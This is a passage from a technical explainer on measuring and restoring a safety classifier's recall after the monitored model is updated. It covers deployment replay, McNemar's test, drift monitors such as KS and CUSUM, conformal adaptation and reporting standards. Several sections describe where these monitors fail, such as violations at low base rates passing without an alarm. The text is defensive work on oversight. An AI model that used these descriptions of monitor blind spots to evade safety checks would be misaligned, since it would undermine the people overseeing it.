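2. Have the new model write the next response in each conversation, with the system prompt and settings it will have in use.
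3. Shuffle the old and new responses together and give them to labellers who know neither which model wrote each one nor what the classifier decided. If the old labels date from last year, a stricter reading of the policy could look like a change in recall.
4. Run the unchanged classifier on both sets at its current threshold.

OpenAI replays earlier conversations through candidate models in this way to predict how often a model will misbehave, and calls the method Deployment Simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports a study of GPT-5.4 that covered types of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release. Replay predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54%, close to chance, for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. This is good evidence that replay can predict a new mix of violations,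 but OpenAI's figures don't measure a classifier's recall.

Replay works least well for agents, whose behaviour depends on files, network services and other software that the developer has to imitate. It also can't include requests that people will make only after they have a more capable model. Outside evaluators rarely have access to private conversations, so OpenAI has examined whether they could use the public WildChat collection instead.

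Suppose the replay gives these results, weighted to represent a million responses from each model.

| Kind of violation | Old model: violations | Recall | Missed | New model: violations | Recall | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 500 | 90% | 50 | 100 | 90% | 10 |
| Cybercrime | 300 | 80% | 60 | 300 | 60% | 120 |
| Self-harm | 200 | 95% | 10 | 100 | 95% | 5 |
| All | 1,000 | 88% | 120 | 500 | 73% | 135 |

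Overall recall falls by 15 percentage points. If the classifier had kept its old recall on each kind of violation, the new mix would have lowered overall recall to 85%, so the other 12 points come from lower recall on cybercrime. Misses per million rise from 120 to 135 even though the new model writes half as many violations. The developer should also compare false-positive rates before and after the update. If the rate also fell, the new model's responses might be getting lower scores in general. If it rose from 1.0% to 1.2%, the problem is more likely to be specific to cybercrime.

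This reading requires enough labeled violations from each model. With 100 cybercrime violations from each, a fall in recall from 80% to 60% has a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 32 points. With 20 from each, the interval includes zero.

### What a fixed regression set adds

A regression set is a fixed collection of responses with settled labels that the developer runs through the classifier at every update. An unchanged text classifier should give these responses the same scores as before, so any difference points to a fault in the surrounding system, such as a new chat format or a shorter input limit.

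Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested three reasoning models as safety judges with a limit of 16 output tokens. None of them gave a valid score for any of 100 prompts, because their hidden reasoning used up the limit. If software treated these empty answers as "safe", recall would be zero.

For a probe, the developer runs the stored texts in the regression set through the new model, so any change in the scores comes from the new model's activations. The developer can also use the set to check whether a retrained classifier misses violations that the previous version caught.

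The stored set can't measure recall on the new model's responses. In the example above, a text classifier's score on the set would not change after the update, even though its recall on the model's own responses fell from 88% to 73%. The set also becomes easier over time if developers retrain the classifier whenever it fails on one of the stored responses. A sensible compromise is to keep the old responses, add a batch from each new model and report every batch separately.

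### Comparing two classifiers with McNemar's test

Suppose the developer retrains the classifier to improve its recall on cybercrime. The old and retrained classifiers then judge the same 200 violating responses from the new model, none of which were in the training data.

| | Retrained version catches | Retrained version misses |
|---|---|---|
| Current version catches | 140 | 6 |
| Current version misses | 20 | 34 |

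Recall is 146 / 200, or 73%, for the current version and 160 / 200, or 80%, for the retrained one. McNemar's test uses only the 26 responses on which they disagree. If the two versions had equal recall, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. With b and c as the two counts of disagreements:

test statistic = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (20 − 6)² / 26 = 7.5

Values above 3.84 occur less than 5% of the time when the classifiers are equally good. For small counts, calculating the coin-toss probability exactly is better. A split at least as uneven as 20 to 6 would happen by chance about 0.9% of the time, so the retrained version probably has higher recall. The 95% interval for the improvement is about 2 to 12 percentage points.

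Treating the two results as coming from separate sets of 200 responses would give a probability of about 10%, and the developer might wrongly dismiss the improvement. The paired test is more sensitive because it ignores the 174 responses that both versions got right or both got wrong. Even if every disagreement favours the same version, there must be at least six disagreements for the exact probability to fall below 5%.

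The developer should run the test separately on acceptable responses. Suppose that out of 20,000 such responses, the current version alone flags 60 and the retrained version alone flags 110. The statistic is 14.7, so the retrained version clearly raises more false alarms, and its higher recall may come only from giving every response a higher score. To compare recall fairly, the developer can raise the retrained version's threshold until both versions have the same false-positive rate.

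The test assumes that the responses are independent of one another, so the developer shouldn't count translations of one response separately.

### Shadow running and fresh samples

After release, the developer can run the retrained version in shadow mode, where it scores live responses and the system stores its verdicts, but only the current version's verdicts affect users. If the current version cuts off responses as the model writes them, the system has to finish those responses in the background so that the retrained version can score them in full.

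Labelling the disagreements shows which version catches more violations. Suppose the shadow version alone flags 2,000 responses a day and the current version alone flags 1,500. Reviewers read 200 of each and find 20 violations in the shadow version's flags and 4 in the current version's. That suggests switching to the shadow version would catch about 200 more violations a day and lose about 30, a net gain of 170, but it doesn't measure either version's recall.

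The developer should therefore also label a fresh sample of unflagged responses, drawing more of them from scores near the threshold. Comparing the results with the replay's forecast shows whether users' requests have changed.

### Why the flag rate and average confidence mislead

The flag rate is the easiest number to watch because it needs no labels. In the running example, the classifier raised 10,890 flags in a million responses. A drop to about 10,440 after an update could have several explanations.

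| Explanation | Violations | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes half as many violations | 500 | 450 | 50 | 9,995 | 10,445 |
| Recall falls by half | 1,000 | 450 | 550 | 9,990 | 10,440 |
| Fewer false alarms | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 9,540 | 10,440 |

Reviewing the flagged responses can identify the last case, because precision there is 8.6% instead of 4.3%. It can't distinguish between the first two, although one has eleven times as many misses as the other. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) points out that the number of blocked responses doesn't change if an update adds new violations that the classifier lets through.

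Average confidence is no better as a check. If a violation's score falls from 0.95 to 0.05, the classifier goes from catching it to missing it, but its confidence in the verdict is 95% both times, so the average stays the same. In the simulated drift that Sahoo and colleagues tested, verdicts given with 90% confidence were right only 56% of the time. They conclude that developers need fresh labelled data at every model update.

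### Detecting a shift from the scores

Comparing the whole distribution of scores is more informative than comparing averages. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 95% of the old model's responses score below 0.1 and 88% of the new model's do, the gap at that point is 0.07.

Leong used this statistic to monitor four classifiers that read prompts. Each test began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 of a different kind, mostly harmful, such as paraphrased requests or requests in Singlish. The monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with the first 100 or 200. To set the alarm level, Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams with no shift, recorded the highest statistic in each and took the 97th percentile of those 50 values.

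The monitor eventually raised an alarm in all 800 tests. In 106 of them, it also raised one before the shift or in a matching stream without a shift, which left 694 clean detections (86.8%). With a window of 100, the alarm came an average of about 40 prompts after the shift. When the shift was to paraphrased prompts, the monitor took about 28 prompts to detect it for a small fine-tuned classifier and 86 for ShieldGemma, so one setting won't suit every classifier.

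These shifts were large because every prompt after the change was of the new kind. In a further test on one classifier, new material had to make up at least 20% of the stream for the KS monitor to detect it 80% of the time. In a simulation, CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations, detected new material that made up 4% of the stream after about 930 prompts. Violations may be only 0.1% of live traffic, so a classifier could start missing all of them without triggering either monitor. Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) also warn in *DriftGuard* that monitoring all traffic together can hide a shift confined to one kind of harm.

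False alarms are common when harmless traffic is varied. When Leong mixed ordinary prompts with code, creative writing and multi-turn conversations, the KS monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the alarm threshold on the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. A new model with a different writing style could presumably cause false alarms too, so an alarm is a reason to label a sample. The absence of an alarm is weak evidence that recall has held up.

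### Conformal adaptation

Leong also tested conformal prediction as a possible automatic response to an alarm. This method gives each text a set of plausible labels, and the system abstains when the set doesn't identify a single label. The example below uses a 90% coverage target, meaning that the set should contain the correct label for 90% of texts.

1. Take 99 labelled examples. For each, subtract from 1 the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. The result is the example's nonconformity, which is high when the classifier was badly wrong.
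2. Sort the values and take the 90th lowest, since 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90. Suppose it is 0.55.
3. For a new text, keep each label whose nonconformity would be at most 0.55. A text scored 0.9 for "unsafe" keeps only "unsafe". A text scored 0.5 keeps both labels.
4. Abstain if both labels remain or neither does, and send the text to a person or a stronger classifier.
5. After an alarm, train a small model to tell the 99 examples from recent texts, and give more weight to examples that resemble the recent ones. Suppose the nine examples with nonconformity above 0.55 get a weight of 3 and the rest keep a weight of 1. Adding 1 for the new text makes a total weight of 118, and 90% of that is 106.2. The running total now passes this mark at the 96th example instead of the 90th. If its nonconformity is 0.80, every text scored between 0.2 and 0.8 keeps both labels, and the system abstains more often.

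The method needs no new labels and does not change the flagging threshold. Steps 1 to 4 guarantee coverage only if new texts come from the same distribution as the examples. Step 5 extends the guarantee to new kinds of text if the weights are accurate and a given text would still get the same label.

In Leong's tests, the weights made no difference for three of the four classifiers. The small model could separate old texts from new ones perfectly, so every example got the same minimum weight. For the fourth, a small classifier, coverage on paraphrased prompts rose from 39.5% to 78.5%. Compressing the texts' embeddings to 32 numbers helped on one type of shift, raising Llama Guard 3's coverage from 55.5% to 88.5%. However, Leong didn't measure how often the system abstained, and a system that always abstained by keeping both labels would have 100% coverage. The tests also broke the method's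 assumptions, because all the calibration examples were harmless and all the later ones were harmful.

Meeting a 90% coverage target wouldn't protect recall. If one response in a thousand is a violation, the system could give every violation the single label "safe" and still meet the target. Calibrating separately on violating responses would fix this, but the developer would need labelled violations from the new model. Gibbs and Candès, in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, describe a method that adjusts the prediction sets as the data change. The method needs the true label soon after each prediction, which is rarely available in safety monitoring.

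### Predicting whether a verdict is correct

Privacy agreements prevent some developers from reading any live traffic. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tests a way for Microsoft to check a guard model under that restriction. A separate model receives a text and the guard model's verdict, and predicts whether the verdict is correct. It learns from labeled public data, so nobody has to read or label the private text.

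The researchers used 13 datasets of prompts and other inputs, holding out each in turn to simulate unfamiliar traffic. GPT-5.4 with ten labelled examples in its prompt gave the best results. The middle column below also shows the accuracy you would get by assuming that every verdict is correct.

| Guard model | Verdicts that were correct | Accuracy of the best GPT-5.4 evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 84% |
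| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 79% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 69% | 83% |

Because there are only two possible verdicts, an evaluator that judges a "safe" verdict to be wrong is calling the text unsafe. The evaluator is in effect a second classifier, and these gains partly reflect that GPT-5.4 is stronger than the guard models it checked. Like any model that supplies reference labels, GPT-5.4 can make the same mistakes as the models it checks.

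GPT-5.4's interface didn't provide probabilities, so the researchers used smaller evaluators to test calibration. Even the best had an expected calibration error of 0.206, about 20 percentage points, which rules out using the probabilities to count misses. If an evaluator overestimated the chance of a miss by one percentage point across 989,110 unflagged responses, the count would include about 9,900 misses that didn't exist, compared with 100 real ones.

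The ranking of verdicts by score held up better. When the strongest small evaluator checked gpt-oss-safeguard, the verdicts it rated most reliable were correct about 37 percentage points more often than those it rated least reliable. Faulkner and colleagues recommend using the scores to decide which verdicts to send to a stronger system. Where people can read some of the traffic, they could also use the scores to define the strata for a labelled sample.

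### Choosing a repair

| What the checks show | Repair |
|---|---|
| Recall on each kind of violation is unchanged, and misses haven't risen | None |
| A text classifier's scores on the regression set have changed | Fix the input format or settings |
| Recall recovers when the old false-positive rate is restored | Move the threshold |
| The ranking is good, but the scores no longer match the share of violations | Recalibrate |
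| Recall on some kind stays low at the old false-positive rate | Retrain on the new model's responses |
| Labellers disagree about a new type of response | Rewrite the policy, then relabel |

Moving the threshold is the easiest repair. Suppose recall falls from 90% to 75% after an update while the false-positive rate falls from 1% to 0.3%. The developer scores 10,000 acceptable responses from the new model and sets the threshold at the 100th-highest score, which restores the 1% false-positive rate. If recall returns to 89%, the scores had simply moved down, as can happen with a probe. If it reaches only 78%, the classifier has become worse at telling violations from acceptable responses, which moving the threshold can't fix.

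Some classifiers are hard to adjust this way. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that 99.8% of a reasoning guard model's scores were at 0 or 1, and that the model kept only about a tenth of its recall when limited to a 1% false-positive rate. A version that gave only a label had smoother scores, and temperature scaling cut its calibration error from 4.3% to 1.5%.

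Recalibration can't make up for what a classifier hasn't learned. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tested systems that abstain when unsure, on data that included requests outside an assistant's scope. When only the share of out-of-scope requests changed, precision fell to 75.3%. Reweighting restored it to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. When the correct labels for 10% of similar-looking inputs changed, recalibrating on fresh labels made the system abstain on everything. A policy change has the same effect on a safety classifier, because the same text now needs a different label.

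Sandoval and Topcu tried to avoid retraining by adding probes that read the classifier's own activations. Separate probes for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts estimate whether the verdict is wrong, and the system reverses those that probably are. Across three classifiers and two datasets, the method caught 29% to 81% of the violations the classifiers had missed. For Llama Guard 3 on one dataset, it caught 70%, but the false-positive rate rose from 4.9% to 8.0%.

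They then simulated 100 episodes in which a new kind of harm entered the traffic. After an alarm, the system used up to 300 new labels to update the probes and tested the updated probes on 300 other examples. It accepted the update if recall and the false-positive rate were no more than five percentage points worse than before the shift. After four failed attempts, it fine-tuned the classifier instead. An update passed in 79 episodes, which used a median of 600 labels.

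That overstates how much the updates repaired. Recall improved in only 44 of the 79 updates, and the median change was 1.4 points. Each recall measurement had a standard error of three to seven points, so many accepted updates may have made no real difference. In the median case, the alarm also came only after the new material had reached 11.5% of traffic. It is still sensible for a developer to copy the sequence of alarm, labels, test and retraining, but with a larger test set.

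If the classifier needs retraining, the new data should include responses from both the old and the new model. Liu and colleagues reported in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) that guard models trained on responses from a variety of models generalised better than those trained on responses from one. In the one episode where Sandoval and Topcu carried out the fine-tuning, recall rose by 6.3 points, but the false-positive rate exceeded the limit in four of five runs. Refitting the probes afterwards brought the rate back within the limit in all five. A developer should therefore reset the threshold after retraining and repeat the comparison on data that neither version has used.

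### What a published recall figure should state

| Item | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Version of the monitored model, and of the classifier | A new version of either can change recall |
| Version of the policy | It determines which responses count as violations |
| Threshold, with the false-positive rate there | A lower threshold can raise recall at the cost of more false alarms |
| Sample: source, dates, selection method and number of violations | Test prompts, flagged traffic and random traffic give different figures |
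| Source of the labels | Agreement with another model is relative recall |
| Confidence interval | A figure based on 20 violations is much less certain than one based on 1,000 |

For the retraining example, a complete statement about the current version might read: "Classifier 4, at a threshold of 0.5 and a false-positive rate of 1.2%, caught 146 of 200 violating responses (73%, 95% interval 66% to 79%). Model 2.1 wrote the responses in a replay of randomly chosen conversations from September, and two trained reviewers labelled them under policy 3."
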